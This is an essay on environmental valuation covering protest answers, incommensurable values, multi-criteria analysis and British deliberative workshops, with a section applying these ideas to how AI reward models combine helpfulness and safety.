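Some people who answer ordinary valuation surveys also refuse to trade environmental damage for money. Beckerman and Pasek (1997), in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, quote the philosopher Brian Barry, who reports that in some surveys up to half the respondents become very angry when asked what they would accept in return for damage to the environment, and quite a few throw the interviewer out. O'Neill and Spash (2000), in *Conceptions of Value in Environmental Decision-Making*, report that up to 25% of respondents in studies of wildlife, coral reefs, wetlands and forests give reasons that rule out any trade. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. Someone who puts the survival of a species first will compare two plans on money only if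 the species is equally safe under both. Some people hold this view only above a certain standard of living.

Other protests are about who should pay. One English respondent was asked to contribute to a scheme that compensated farmers for protecting wildlife. The respondent questioned how the farmers differed from a factory that dumps chemicals in a river, and asked, "If they're doing it, why are we paying them?"

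When people offer zero, analysts usually ask why. If people say that they can't afford to pay or don't care about the place, analysts keep the zero. If they say that the polluter should pay, or that nobody should price nature, analysts label the answer a protest and commonly delete it. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 600 offer $50, 200 offer nothing because they don't care, and 200 refuse on principle. Deleting the refusals gives an average of $37.50, and counting them as zeros gives $30. Applying the first average to the whole population in effect assumes that the objectors would pay what everyone else would on average. Counting the refusals as zeros treats people who think the place is beyond price as if it were worth nothing to them.

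Taking the objectors literally doesn't work either, because if one person would accept no sum for the loss of a marsh, the total compensation owed has no upper limit and that person can block any project. Analysts therefore have a reason to exclude such answers, but O'Neill and Spash note that some people who do name a sum hold the same views as those who refuse, so excluding the refusals doesn't remove those views from the sample. A referendum format hides the problem because a protest "no" looks the same as a "no" from someone who doesn't care.

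### Why money can be an insult

Someone can refuse to put a price on a thing without claiming that its value is infinite. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrates this with an example retold by Beckerman and Pasek. A man may take a well-paid job that keeps him away from his wife for some months, provided she agrees. But it would be contemptible for him to accept the same money simply to leave her for the same months. In the second case he is selling her companionship, and a husband who would do that already has a different relationship with his wife.

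O'Neill and Spash argue that loyalty to a place can consist partly in a refusal to trade it, so that "to accept a price is then an act of betrayal" and to offer one is a bribe. On this view, a survey cannot measure the worth of such a tie by asking for its price, because a person who names a price has begun to give up the tie. A respondent in a study of the Pevensey Levels, a marsh in southern England, spoke of what people leave to their children's children and said, "It's a heritage. It's not an open cattle market."

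Under this argument, only some dealings in money are wrong. In another of Beckerman and Pasek's examples, a tourist smashes Canova's sculpture *The Three Graces* and cheerfully offers more than its market price of nearly £8 million. Most people would feel that the payment didn't make up for the loss, but many of them could accept selling the sculpture to a foreign museum that would look after it. Similarly, the Dongria Kondh objected to one particular exchange, and they could still sell crops grown on the hills or bargain with the state over a road without being inconsistent.

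O'Neill and Spash also cite a Swiss survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee that seems to show the effect. In the survey, 50.8% of residents said they would permit a waste repository in their community. When the question included government compensation for every resident, only 24.6% said they would. The offer may have felt like a bribe, as O'Neill and Spash suggest. It may also have made people suspect that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought.

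### Comparing without a common unit

Even if some losses have no price, officials need a way to decide. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill propose *weak comparability*. Under *strong comparability*, all options can be ranked by a single sense of "better", whether or not a unit measures how much better one is than another. Under weak comparability, one plan for a hill may be better for income and worse for worship, and there may be no fact about which is better overall. People can still choose between the plans for good reasons, as with Neurath's two factories.

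*Multi-criteria evaluation* puts this into practice. Analysts list the options and the criteria, describe how each option does on each criterion in whatever terms suit that criterion, and leave the results side by side in a table. The Commission's findings on Coronation Hill fit easily into such a table.

| Criterion | Mine | No mine |
|---|---|---|
| Net economic benefit | $82 million | None |
| Wildlife, archaeology and tourism | Very small damage, if well managed | No damage from mining |
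| Integrity of the national park | Compromised, in many people's view | Intact |
| Wishes of the senior custodians | Overridden | Respected |
| Jawoyn religious life | Harder to sustain | Not disturbed by mining |

One advantage of the method is that a table can include public concerns without pricing them, as the third row does. The Commission never found a satisfactory definition of the park's integrity, but the table can still record that 61% of the public agreed that mining greatly reduces the value of national parks.

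Analysts then need a rule for comparing the options in the table. If they weight each row and add up the weighted scores, enough gold can again outweigh any objection. *Outranking* methods avoid this by comparing the options in pairs. The mine outranks leaving the hill alone only if it does at least as well on enough of the important criteria and is not unacceptably worse on any of them. An analyst can therefore treat the custodians' opposition as a veto. If neither option outranks the other, the method leaves them unranked.

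The analyst has a great deal of influence over the result. The last two rows of the table overlap, and splitting one objection into two gives it more weight wherever the number of criteria matters. Somebody also has to decide which losses are unacceptable, because that can't be calculated. At least this decision is visible, unlike an analyst's deletion of a refusal from a spreadsheet.

### The case for a price

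Beckerman and Pasek accept that some environmental values are incommensurable with market ones, but they doubt that nature has a special moral standing. The environment gives people food, beauty and awe, but so do many market goods. Health care and education, which may lose money to conservation, seem to them more directly connected with respect for human life. They say environmentalists rarely offer a moral theory that would give a forest special standing. They trace the incommensurability instead to people's obligations to one another, to future generations and to other species.

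This is a reasonable challenge to someone who defends a river for its intrinsic value. It has less force against the Jawoyn and the Dongria Kondh, whose case does not depend on nature having value apart from people. They were defending a relationship and a religious practice, and a well-developed moral theory supports freedom of religion.

Beckerman and Pasek's point about scarcity applies to everyone. People can settle a debate over evolution and creationism without taking money from anybody, but money spent on a forest is not available for a hospital. A parent may spend everything to save a child, but a country can't spend its whole income to prevent one more death. Public debate doesn't remove this problem. A town that has just voted for an expensive road tunnel may refuse to protect a forest that it would have protected if the forest vote had come first, so votes are open to embedding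 just as surveys are. Without a formula that people accept as fair, officials and lobbyists also have more room to get their way.

Giving up $82 million doesn't necessarily mean that the Australian government put a price on Bula. A man who turns down $82 million to leave his wife shows that he prefers her to the money, but not that he would leave her for a larger sum. Governments would find it harder to refuse no matter how large the sum, because one day the mine may be worth $82 billion and the money may be meant for hospitals.

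Leaving the environmental loss unpriced can also give a place less protection. Under the usual rule, a project should go ahead if its net benefit is greater than the environmental loss it causes. *Sustainability and Environmental Valuation* (Common, Blamey and Norton, 1993) sets out this rule in order to question it. If analysts leave out the loss, any profitable mine passes, as dams did before Krutilla. But pricing the loss doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will use the figure. *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report any use of their results in policy, and at Coronation Hill the commissioners had a very large figure and set it aside.

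Some refusals may be bargaining. Landowners who say they will never sell sometimes mean that the offer is too low, and the mining companies accused the Jawoyn of something similar. The difference is hard to detect in a survey, because respondents lose nothing by refusing. The Swiss result counts against bargaining as a general explanation, since people holding out for money should become more willing when it is offered. *The Values of Nature* (Spash and Smith, 2021) mentions other cases that count against it, in which people risk or lose their lives to protect a place. Objectors may also reject the terms of the bargain. When another company wanted to mine at Jabiluka, also surrounded by Kakadu, supporters of the mine said that royalties could pay for clinics and schools. The senior traditional owner, Yvonne Margarula, replied that other Australians get these as a right, without giving up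 land.

### Where AI raters can say no

When AI developers ask raters to choose between two responses, the raters usually can't reject both. Suppose a mining company asks a model for a speech that will persuade villagers to sell a sacred hill. A rater who thinks no model should write such a speech must still choose between two drafts, and picking the more polished one is recorded as a preference for it. The parallel with valuation surveys is an inference, but the same information is lost. The developer can't tell whether the rater objected or was indifferent, and doesn't learn the reason for any objection or whether the rater has a special claim to be heard.

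A "both unacceptable" option helps only if developers act on the answers. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for rejecting both responses, so developers have to treat such answers as ties, drop them, or handle them outside the reward model. Discarding pairs on which raters disagree, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises, can remove a minority's objection, much as analysts do when they drop protest answers.

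AI developers could not simply copy Niyamgiri, where the court knew which hill was at stake and which villages used it, and the ministry had to take the villages' answer into account. A rater seldom has such standing over the subject of a request, and if every rater had a veto, the resulting model would refuse to discuss almost anything. Developers could keep raters' refusals separate from their preferences, ask for the reasons, and settle in advance whose refusal should be decisive on which subjects. Deciding whose refusal should be decisive is the hardest of these steps, and the Commission spent much of its time on that question with the Jawoyn.

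## One score for many values in AI training

Many ordinary requests to an AI system involve trade-offs between values. One reply can be more useful but less safe than another, or kinder but less honest. Developers often handle these trade-offs the way cost-benefit analysts do, by converting everything into one number. The simplest conversion is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score on each value by a weight and adds up the results.

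### The reply that no weights select

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks a model for code to analyse a system's weaknesses. Suppose the model could write a working attack, refuse, or explain the weaknesses but leave out the most dangerous steps. The scores below are invented, and the last three columns show each response's weighted sum under different weights for usefulness and safety.

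| Reply | Usefulness | Safety | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Guarded explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No choice of weights ranks the guarded explanation first. If usefulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the attack totals 10w, the refusal 10(1 − w) and the explanation 4, and the larger of the first two totals is always at least 5. Yet neither the attack nor the refusal beats the explanation on both values, and a developer who required a score of at least 3 on each would choose the explanation.

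A coin toss between the attack and the refusal would average 5 on each value, so a reply that scores 4 on each looks poor by comparison. Comparing averages makes sense for values that matter only in total, such as the minutes a model saves its users. But no user here would receive the average reply, because half would get a working attack and the other half a refusal.

Bao and colleagues call this kind of loss *value flattening*. The guarded explanation is on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no alternative matches on every value and beats on at least one. But it is on a part of the frontier that bends inwards, where maximizing a weighted sum cannot select it. A sum can also hide a serious violation of one value behind a high score on another. Bao and colleagues therefore want developers to report each value separately and to use thresholds or strict priorities when the stakes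 are high.

Bao and colleagues also wrote 91 test prompts and collected 364 replies from four models. Only 13.7% of the replies dealt with the conflict, disagreement or missing information in the way they recommend, or 27.2% if partial successes count. They present this as a demonstration, not a benchmark. It suggests that models seldom respond this way, but it doesn't show that weighted sums are the cause, because the test did not compare models trained with different kinds of reward.

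### Thresholds inside a single score

One could reply that the problem is the plain sum, not the use of a single number. If the formula adds the two values but subtracts 100 when either is below 3, the attack and the refusal each score −90 and the guarded explanation scores 8. If it multiplies the values, the scores are 0, 0 and 16. The mathematician John Nash proposed a product of this kind for bargaining, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses it to model two parties dividing a resource.

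A reward model trained on people's overall choices doesn't have to add up separate scores either. If raters usually prefer the guarded explanation, the model will give it the highest score. The blind spot is therefore mainly a problem for developers who score helpfulness and safety separately and then add the scores.

Strict priorities are harder to express with weights. If obeying a shutdown command counts for 1,000, a task worth 1,001 outweighs it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) puts the shutdown command on a separate level, so no task can outweigh it. This works well for a command that people give rarely and clearly, but it can produce absurd results for values that come in degrees. If safety always comes first, a reply that scores 3.1 on safety and 0 on usefulness beats one that scores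 3 on safety and 10 on usefulness. Setting a minimum safety score of 3 avoids that result, but then a great deal depends on whether a reply scores 2.9 or 3.

### Sorbet, pie and whipped cream

Even a well-designed score can only rank one option above, below or equal to another. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) argues that options can also be related in a fourth way.

Suppose a diner tries lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. The cook adds whipped cream to the pie, and the diner likes it better than the plain pie but still not better than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally good, anything better than the plain pie would also have been better than the sorbet. So they were not equally good, although neither was better. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

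Chang rejects the explanation that the diner doesn't know which dessert is better, because people have authority over what tastes better to them right now, just as they have authority over whether a week of severe pain would hurt them more than a year of moderate headaches. Chang also doesn't conclude that such options are incomparable. People plausibly make hard choices between careers or places to live rationally, which would be difficult to explain if the options could not be compared. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they differ in kind and are close in overall value, but neither is better and they are not equal.

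Many philosophers disagree with the parity account of hard choices. *Parity versus Ignorance* lists three rival explanations: the options are incomparable, it is vague how they compare, or people can never find out how they compare. On all four accounts, a reward model has no good basis for confidently ranking one option in a hard choice above the other.

If the argument is right, people's choices can also follow a pattern that the Bradley–Terry formula can't reproduce. Suppose the diner chooses many times, picks pie with cream over plain pie 95% of the time, and splits evenly between plain pie and sorbet. Plain pie and sorbet must then have the same score, so the formula predicts that pie with cream will also beat sorbet 95% of the time. But a diner who finds that choice hard might pick pie with cream only slightly more than half the time, and then no three scores would fit all three results.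 The same could happen with two very different replies to a request if a developer corrected a spelling mistake in one of them.

### Letting people say they cannot compare

Benavoli and colleagues offer a formula that does fit the pattern. They assume that a person cares about two values and, when forced to choose, weighs them slightly differently on each occasion. The probability that the person picks x over y is then roughly

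$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

where d₁ and d₂ are x's advantages on the two values, t is the average weight on the first value, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ again converts the result into a probability. Say the sorbet scores 10 for freshness and 0 for comfort, the plain pie 0 and 10, and the pie with cream 0 and 11. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the diner splits evenly between sorbet and plain pie, picks the pie with cream over the sorbet 59% of the time, and practically always picks it over the plain pie. The denominator is large when the options pull in opposite directions, so people look most erratic where the trade-off is sharpest.

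A machine that assumes a single set of preferences will mistake this variation for error. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can act, do nothing or let the person decide. They prove that the assistant will never let the person decide if it treats the person as error-prone and is certain of its own estimate of what the person wants. They propose letting people answer that they cannot compare two options, and learning a separate scale for each value. This allows for *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. The assistant then has grounds to prefer an action only if it is better on every scale. None of the three replies to the cybersecurity expert meets this condition, so the assistant would be undecided, and this would happen more often as it tracked more values.

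A person who says "I can't choose" may be torn between strong priorities or may see nothing at stake. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley that will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, and another that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice records both cases in the same way. In the paper's simulations, letting simulated raters report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. Real raters might use the option less carefully, for instance to get through difficult items quickly.

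Flanigan and Si identify another loss that an extra answer option would not fix. Someone may want a rule that does not harm one group disproportionately. Whom the rule should spare in one case then depends on whom it spares in all the others, so the person cannot express this priority by judging cases one at a time. Similarly, someone might want a language model's examples of corrupt politicians not to all come from the same party. The pattern across replies could be objectionable even if no single reply was. Flanigan and Si show that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases.

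In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) doubts that ordinary raters can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and warns that a small group of trained experts would not be representative. But raters may not need to make this distinction themselves, because a developer could slightly improve one of the two replies and ask again. Raters who were indifferent should now choose the improved reply, while those who felt torn should still be unable to choose. The statistician Leonard Savage described a similar test in 1954. The developer's test would require an extra question, and it would not separate people who are torn from people who are unsure of the facts.

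### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies the idea of parity to AI design, arguing that machines should recognise hard choices. Wang quotes the instruction that in such cases a machine should "halt its processing and await human input". Chang holds that, as far as the options themselves go, a coin toss is always permissible when they are incomparable or when nobody knows which is better, but not when they are on a par. In that case people can do better by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason in its favour. Someone who commits to philosophy over law, for example, then has more reason to be a philosopher. On Chang's view, a machine can't make that commitment on a person's behalf.

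Work on a system of this kind has begun, but on a small scale. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year, government-funded research project that works with what it calls "toy" models. In its main example, a hiring system flags two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. This decision settles the case and adjusts the system for later ones. The team is also making a prototype app to help people think through their own hard choices. The faculty reports no test results, and none seem to have been published.

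It is also unclear how a machine would detect a hard choice. Listing the options on the Pareto frontier isn't enough because, as Wang points out, the list can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect. Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights. The system has a preference if all the models score the same option highest, and otherwise the choice is hard. The three sets of weights in the table above give different rankings of the attack and the refusal. The rankings would still differ if the attack's usefulness rose from 10 to 11, as the small-improvement argument requires.

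Wang has not tested this idea, and the same table shows a weakness in it. None of the models ranks the guarded explanation first. A person who saw only the top-ranked responses would have to choose between a working attack and a refusal, without learning that a compromise existed. Detecting hard choices therefore does not stop weighted sums from overlooking compromises, and a system would need a separate remedy for each of the two problems.

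A more basic objection, raised in *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), is that a system that keeps several values separate still has to pick one option when it acts. It can use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, so in Spizzirri's view such methods only postpone weighing the values against each other. The system does have to choose, but it doesn't follow that the values had a common scale all along. The ban on mining at Coronation Hill, for example, didn't reveal a price for Bula.

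Waiting for a person to decide also has consequences. A self-driving car that stopped to consult its passenger about every trade-off between speed and risk would be useless and sometimes dangerous. If a model won't answer the cybersecurity expert until somebody has reviewed the case, the delay is in effect a refusal. Wang accepts that people cannot intervene in every decision, and thinks the case for intervening is strongest where decisions are infrequent and slow.

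People can also choose a rule instead of deciding each case. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but transport takes time and can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and plotted each one's effect on deaths, regional fairness and distance. They discarded any rule that was worse than another on all three measures and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen rule then ranks patients automatically, so surgeons don't have to debate fairness while the organ deteriorates. The approach suits a task with a few known outcomes much better than it suits a general-purpose chatbot.

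In a February 2026 interview with Ruth Chang for the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, the interviewer objected that a machine that ignores parity will go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be good, but the child has lost the chance to decide who to be. This is a convincing reason not to let a model settle a user's personal choices, but it has much less force where the user has nothing to commit to, such as the wording of a routine email. If two options are on a par, a machine that picks either one has at least not picked a worse option.

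### Looking for a better option first

People facing a dilemma often look for a third option before they decide how much each value counts. London and Mohseni give a formal account of this. Suppose a writer asks a model whether a first novel is any good. Saying that it is weak scores 6 for honesty and 4 for kindness, while praising only its strengths scores 4 and 6. But the model could say that the novel is weak and explain how to improve it, which scores 7 and 7, or say that it is weak and nothing more, which scores 5 and 1. If these two versions are equally likely, the original score of 6 and 4 is their average. Once the model separates them, it can choose the more helpful version, which beats every alternative on both values, without assigning weights to honesty and kindness.

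Under their theorem, refining an option in this way has a positive probability of revealing one that is at least as good as the others on every value and better on at least one. The theorem assumes that the person or machine already gives some probability to such outcomes, so its conclusion is close to its premise. It doesn't guarantee success in any particular case or establish how likely success is. The search also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each further step has a fixed cost and brings diminishing gains, one should stop when the expected gain falls below the cost, and should not start if the first step isn't worth it.

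The order they recommend, "refine, then maximize", still seems sensible. A developer who offers raters only a working attack and a refusal will learn how the raters trade usefulness against safety, when a better reply might have made the trade unnecessary. But refinement won't resolve every conflict. It is hard to see how the Coronation Hill mine could have extracted the gold and left Bula undisturbed.

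### What written principles settle

Spizzirri argues that written principles don't avoid the problem, even though a list of principles contains no weights. An instruction to be helpful and harmless is "a statement of the conflict" between the two, not a resolution of it, and the system must still decide which comes first in each case. Wang adds that when developers train a model on written principles, the training process settles the trade-offs with a single score.

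This can happen in the training step of Constitutional AI where a model compares two answers using a randomly chosen principle. Suppose there are only two principles, one favouring the more useful answer and the other the safer one, and each is chosen half the time. The guarded explanation then wins half its comparisons with the attack and half its comparisons with the refusal. The attack and the refusal also split their comparisons evenly, so all three replies get the same score. If the usefulness principle is chosen more often, the attack scores highest, and if the safety principle is, the refusal does. As in the weighted sum, the compromise never scores highest alone, and the frequency of each principle acts as its weight.

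Real constitutions contain more than two principles, and their drafters can write better ones. For example, "Choose the most useful answer that does not contain a working attack" would select the guarded explanation every time. Words can express thresholds, exceptions and priorities that a plain sum cannot. Somebody still has to judge how much detail amounts to a working attack, which leaves a lot of latitude, as Buyl and colleagues found with human raters. People settle part of the trade-off when they draft the principles, a model settles part when it applies them in training, and the finished model settles the rest when it answers a user.

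Leaving some of it until then can lead to a better decision than any weight fixed in advance. By the time the expert asks for the code, the model may know who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed to the test, neither of which the drafters could have known. But nobody may be watching when the model decides. Outsiders can learn from a published list of principles which considerations the developer wants the model to weigh, but to find out how the model trades one against another, they have to test it on cases where the principles conflict.

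## Group discussion instead of individual surveys: British experiments in deliberative valuation

In the 1980s, the philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But almost all of them thought Disney shouldn't build it. Sagoff argued that people think as *consumers* when they consider what they want for themselves, and as *citizens* when they consider what their society ought to do. On this view, a payment survey asks people as consumers about something they should decide as citizens.

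In practice, surveys don't keep the two apart. Blamey thought that many Australians had used the Kakadu survey to express principles, and a British survey about restoring wetlands in the Fens, a drained farming region of eastern England, found something similar. VALSE's *Social Processes for Environmental Valuation* (1998), the final report of a European research project, reports that people who considered the rights of wildlife inviolable offered significantly more than others. So people's convictions affect the figures, but the figures don't include the arguments for those convictions, and nobody has had to answer an objection before naming a sum.

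Critics of payment surveys therefore proposed replacing them with group discussion, or adding discussion to them. Researchers have tried three main designs.

| Design | What participants have to answer | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Individual payment after discussion | What would you pay? | A sum for each person |
| Sum agreed by the group | What is it fair to ask people to pay, or how should we divide a budget? | One price or a set of budgets |
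| Verdict without money | What should be done? | Recommendations with reasons |

### Sixteen jurors in Ely

The third design came to Britain in 1996 as the citizens' jury. Forest Research (2022), a government research agency, describes it as a group of 12 to 25 volunteers who spend several days questioning witnesses and debating before they report. In July 1997 the VALSE researchers held one in Ely, near the Fens, and asked the jurors whether new wetlands in the region should be a priority and, if so, how high.

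A market research company recruited 16 jurors door to door, none with special expertise, to represent a cross-section of the area. The advisory group included both the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and the National Farmers' Union, which had different interests in the answer. Over four days, the jurors heard expert and other witnesses and discussed four options, both in small groups and all together.

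The participants supported a large nature reserve, a "semi-wilderness" where otters, beavers and wild boar might live again. They also supported small wetland schemes run by farmers throughout the Fens. They thought a proposed recreation centre was superficial and doubted its backers' forecasts of visitors and jobs. They unanimously rejected doing nothing. They also added their own option, a local wholesale market for fruit and vegetables modelled on London's Covent Garden, to keep more of the profit from Fens produce in the Fens.

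A payment survey could not have produced that last proposal. In the survey that ran alongside the jury, interviewers asked 713 people what one-off contribution they would make to a trust fund for creating wetland. About 5% refused to answer and 26% said they didn't know. Those people could not reply that the area also needed a vegetable market, or that farmers should do the work.

However, the jury could support all three schemes because nobody asked it to divide a fixed budget between them. It made detailed recommendations about financial incentives, but a council short of money would still have had to decide which scheme to fund first. It is also unclear how much the discussion changed anyone's mind, because VALSE compares the jurors' views with those of the survey respondents, who had answered a different question, and not with the jurors' own views on the first morning. Local councillors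 came away convinced that the exercise was worthwhile, but this doesn't show that they acted on the jury's recommendations.

Aldred and Jacobs (2000), two of the researchers, evaluated the jury in *Citizens and wetlands*. In *Citizens' juries*, Aldred (2001) judged that the critique of cost-benefit analysis was well developed but that accounts of the virtues of deliberation still looked "relatively sketchy". To find out what discussion does, researchers needed to question the same people before and after it.

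### Divers and anglers

They got the chance in the follow-up to the UK National Ecosystem Assessment, a large official study of what nature does for people in Britain. Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making*, studied proposals for marine protected areas. In the winter of 2012–13, 1,683 divers and sea anglers completed an online survey. Each read descriptions of four imaginary sites and said how much they would give, as a one-off donation, to a trust to protect each one. The sites differed in features such as habitat, wildlife, size, distance and restrictions on fishing.

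The following spring, 130 people came to 11 workshops of about four hours each. After a presentation and a 40-minute discussion of marine wildlife, each person stated how much they would donate. Then, as representatives of divers and anglers, they had to agree or vote on a *fair price*, meaning a fair donation to ask of both groups in general.

In the second half, participants told personal stories about places that mattered to them. One diver, an atheist, described an underwater scene as "like a cathedral" and recalled coming out of the water crying. An angler told of taking teenagers fishing, including a 17-year-old who had been to the beach only twice in his life. Everyone then marked their five most important values on a list of 56, which ranged from wealth to honesty, and discussed how their choices related to the sea. After that, they valued four new sites, again individually first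 and then as a group.

| Stage | Average sum per site | Change from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey, individual | £8.86 | |
| After information, individual | £9.22 | +4% |
| After information, fair price | £5.72 | −35% |
| After stories and values, individual | £7.28 | −18% |
| After stories and values, fair price | £4.30 | −51% |

Information alone hardly changed the average. The largest falls came when participants turned from their own donation to the fair price, which was 38% lower in the first round and 41% lower in the second. But at that step people were both deciding together and answering a different question. An angler who would happily give £10 may think it unfair to ask a poorer angler for more than £5, and could reach that conclusion alone. Since nobody had to name a fair price without discussion, we can't tell from the study how much of the fall came from the group.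 Participants had also just seen the same sites, which gave them more time to think.

The reasons behind the sums changed more clearly. In the survey, 26% said they had chosen an amount based on what protecting the particular site was worth, compared with 60 to 64% in the workshops. The share who considered what they could afford rose from 27% to about 38%. The type of seabed barely affected answers in the survey, but several habitats clearly affected them in the workshops. This is good evidence that people were paying closer attention to what they were valuing.

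Discussion didn't fix every problem with the surveys, however. Participants valued a site that protected 15 vulnerable species roughly 30% more than one that protected none, so their answers passed a scope test of sorts. But the site's area had no significant effect, although it ranged from 1 to 1,000 square kilometres.

Most participants felt more confident in their workshop answers than in their survey answers, and most wanted officials to use the workshop values, preferably the group ones. It is not surprising that they liked the format, since they were willing to give up half a day for a discussion. *Public Attitudes to Contingent Valuation and Public Consultation*, by Brouwer, Powe and colleagues, describes support for both individual payment surveys and group deliberation.

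Kenter and colleagues go further and suggest that the group sums may reflect people's welfare better than the individual ones. Participants who had said in the survey that marine sites gave them a sense of health, freedom or belonging voted for higher fair prices, whereas their individual sums showed no such pattern. The result is interesting because the workshops can't have influenced those earlier survey scores. But it comes from only 52 people, and it is odd to measure someone's welfare by what they think others should pay. The lower sums may also be closer to what people would really give, since people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay. The study couldn't test that, because nobody collected the donations.

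### Councillors on the Inner Forth

A second study used choice experiments instead of asking people directly about payment. It took place around the Inner Forth, a Scottish estuary where farming and industry had taken over about half of the tidal habitat, according to Oppla, an online collection of environmental case studies. Kenter, Reed and colleagues describe nine workshops with 52 members of community councils, the most local tier of representation in Scotland, in *Shared, plural and cultural values of ecosystems*.

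Before any discussion, the councillors chose individually between plans for a new conservation area. The plans differed in water quality, bird numbers, bird extinctions, woodland, recreational facilities and cost. The councillors then discussed their most important values and drew a diagram of how the estuary's wildlife, economy and communities affect one another. They made a second set of individual choices, and finally chose as a group, based on what would be a fair price to ask the public to pay.

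Willingness to pay for everything except preventing extinctions fell by 56% after the discussion and by another 39% in the group round, which left it at 27% of its original level. The coefficients on these goods, such as woodland and clean water, did not change significantly. Willingness to pay is each of these coefficients divided by the price coefficient, which must therefore have grown to nearly four times its original size. This suggests that the councillors wanted these goods as much as before but gave much more weight to the money.

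The exception was willingness to pay to prevent extinctions, which fell by 45% after discussion and then did not fall significantly further, so by the end extinctions counted for about twice as much relative to the other features. Kenter (2016) concludes in *Integrating deliberative monetary valuation, systems modelling and participatory mapping* that the discussion and the fair price together moved people towards thinking about public policy, including fairness and responsibility. This fits Sagoff's distinction fairly well, although thinking as a citizen made people less willing to charge for nature, which many of Sagoff's readers would not have expected.

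*Addressing awareness gaps in environmental valuation* reports a similar fall among residents of the same shores. It also reports that people's preferences moved further apart after they learned about the estuary, but moved closer together on the most important points after they talked to one another.

### Adding up answers or forming one together

A standard valuation study produces an *aggregated value*, which combines answers that people gave separately. *Shared values* here are ones that a group forms or states together. Suppose three anglers would give £20, £10 and nothing to protect a reef. The average is £10, so an appeal to 1,000 similar anglers should raise about £10,000. If the three discuss a fair charge, they may settle on £4 each because the third is out of work. Multiplying £4 by 1,000 gives the income from a charge they consider fair, not the reef's total worth to them.

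Adding up what individuals would pay is easiest to defend when the benefits go to separate people who know what they are getting, such as the users of a fishing pier, and when a random sample can represent everyone. It can also cover millions of people, far more than any meeting could. It works less well when people care about one another's benefits. If one angler would pay £10 to use the pier and a friend would pay £5 just so the angler can enjoy it, a total of £15 counts some of the angler's enjoyment twice. Kenter, Carmenta and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a relational biodiversity economics*, add that choices made for individual benefit can damage what a community values together. Their example is modern farming that raises incomes but weakens social ties and shared livelihoods.

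Forming a value together makes more sense when everyone will live under the same rule, when people have to share a burden, or when what is at stake belongs to a community, like a town's identity. It requires a group with some right to speak for the people affected. The village assemblies at Niyamgiri had that right by law. Eleven representatives of local interests who met in Hastings, a fishing town on England's south coast, had a weaker claim to it. Kenter and colleagues report that when the Hastings participants individually rated ten goals for the town, resilience to climate change averaged 60 out of 100, but as a group they agreed on 100. The figures don't show whether participants who had given lower ratings learned something or gave in to the group.

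Pascual and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary and note that both have problems of representation and power. Valuing Nature's *Demystifying shared and social values* (2019) goes further, arguing that discussion is often needed to reveal values that individual questions miss. That may be so, but a value that first appears during a meeting may have been created there rather than revealed, in which case it matters a great deal who attended and who ran the meeting.

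Judging by the procedure, reward models normally aggregate too, since they combine the choices of raters who have not heard one another's reasons. Discussion could not simply replace this aggregation, because no jury can debate hundreds of thousands of pairs of responses. But a jury could debate the instructions that the raters follow, and a few developers have tried public discussions of that kind, some with AI assistance.

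### Who was in the room

Small groups can leave out whole sections of the population. Even a jury of 16 people chosen at random has nearly a one-in-five chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). The marine workshops did not select participants at random. The survey recruited through the clubs' mailing lists, magazines and social media, and none of the anglers in the main workshop sample were women.

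Commercial fishers were the most important group missing from the workshops. Support for banning dredging and trawling rose during the discussions, and one angler called trawling "just criminal, basically". Divers and anglers also became less favourable to sites that restricted their own access. They may have been right on both points, since British regulators consider the environmental impact of angling and diving very low. But participants would have found it harder to agree that trawlers should bear the burden if a trawler skipper had been in the room. The workshops produced a shared value of divers and anglers, and officials would be wrong to treat it as the public's.

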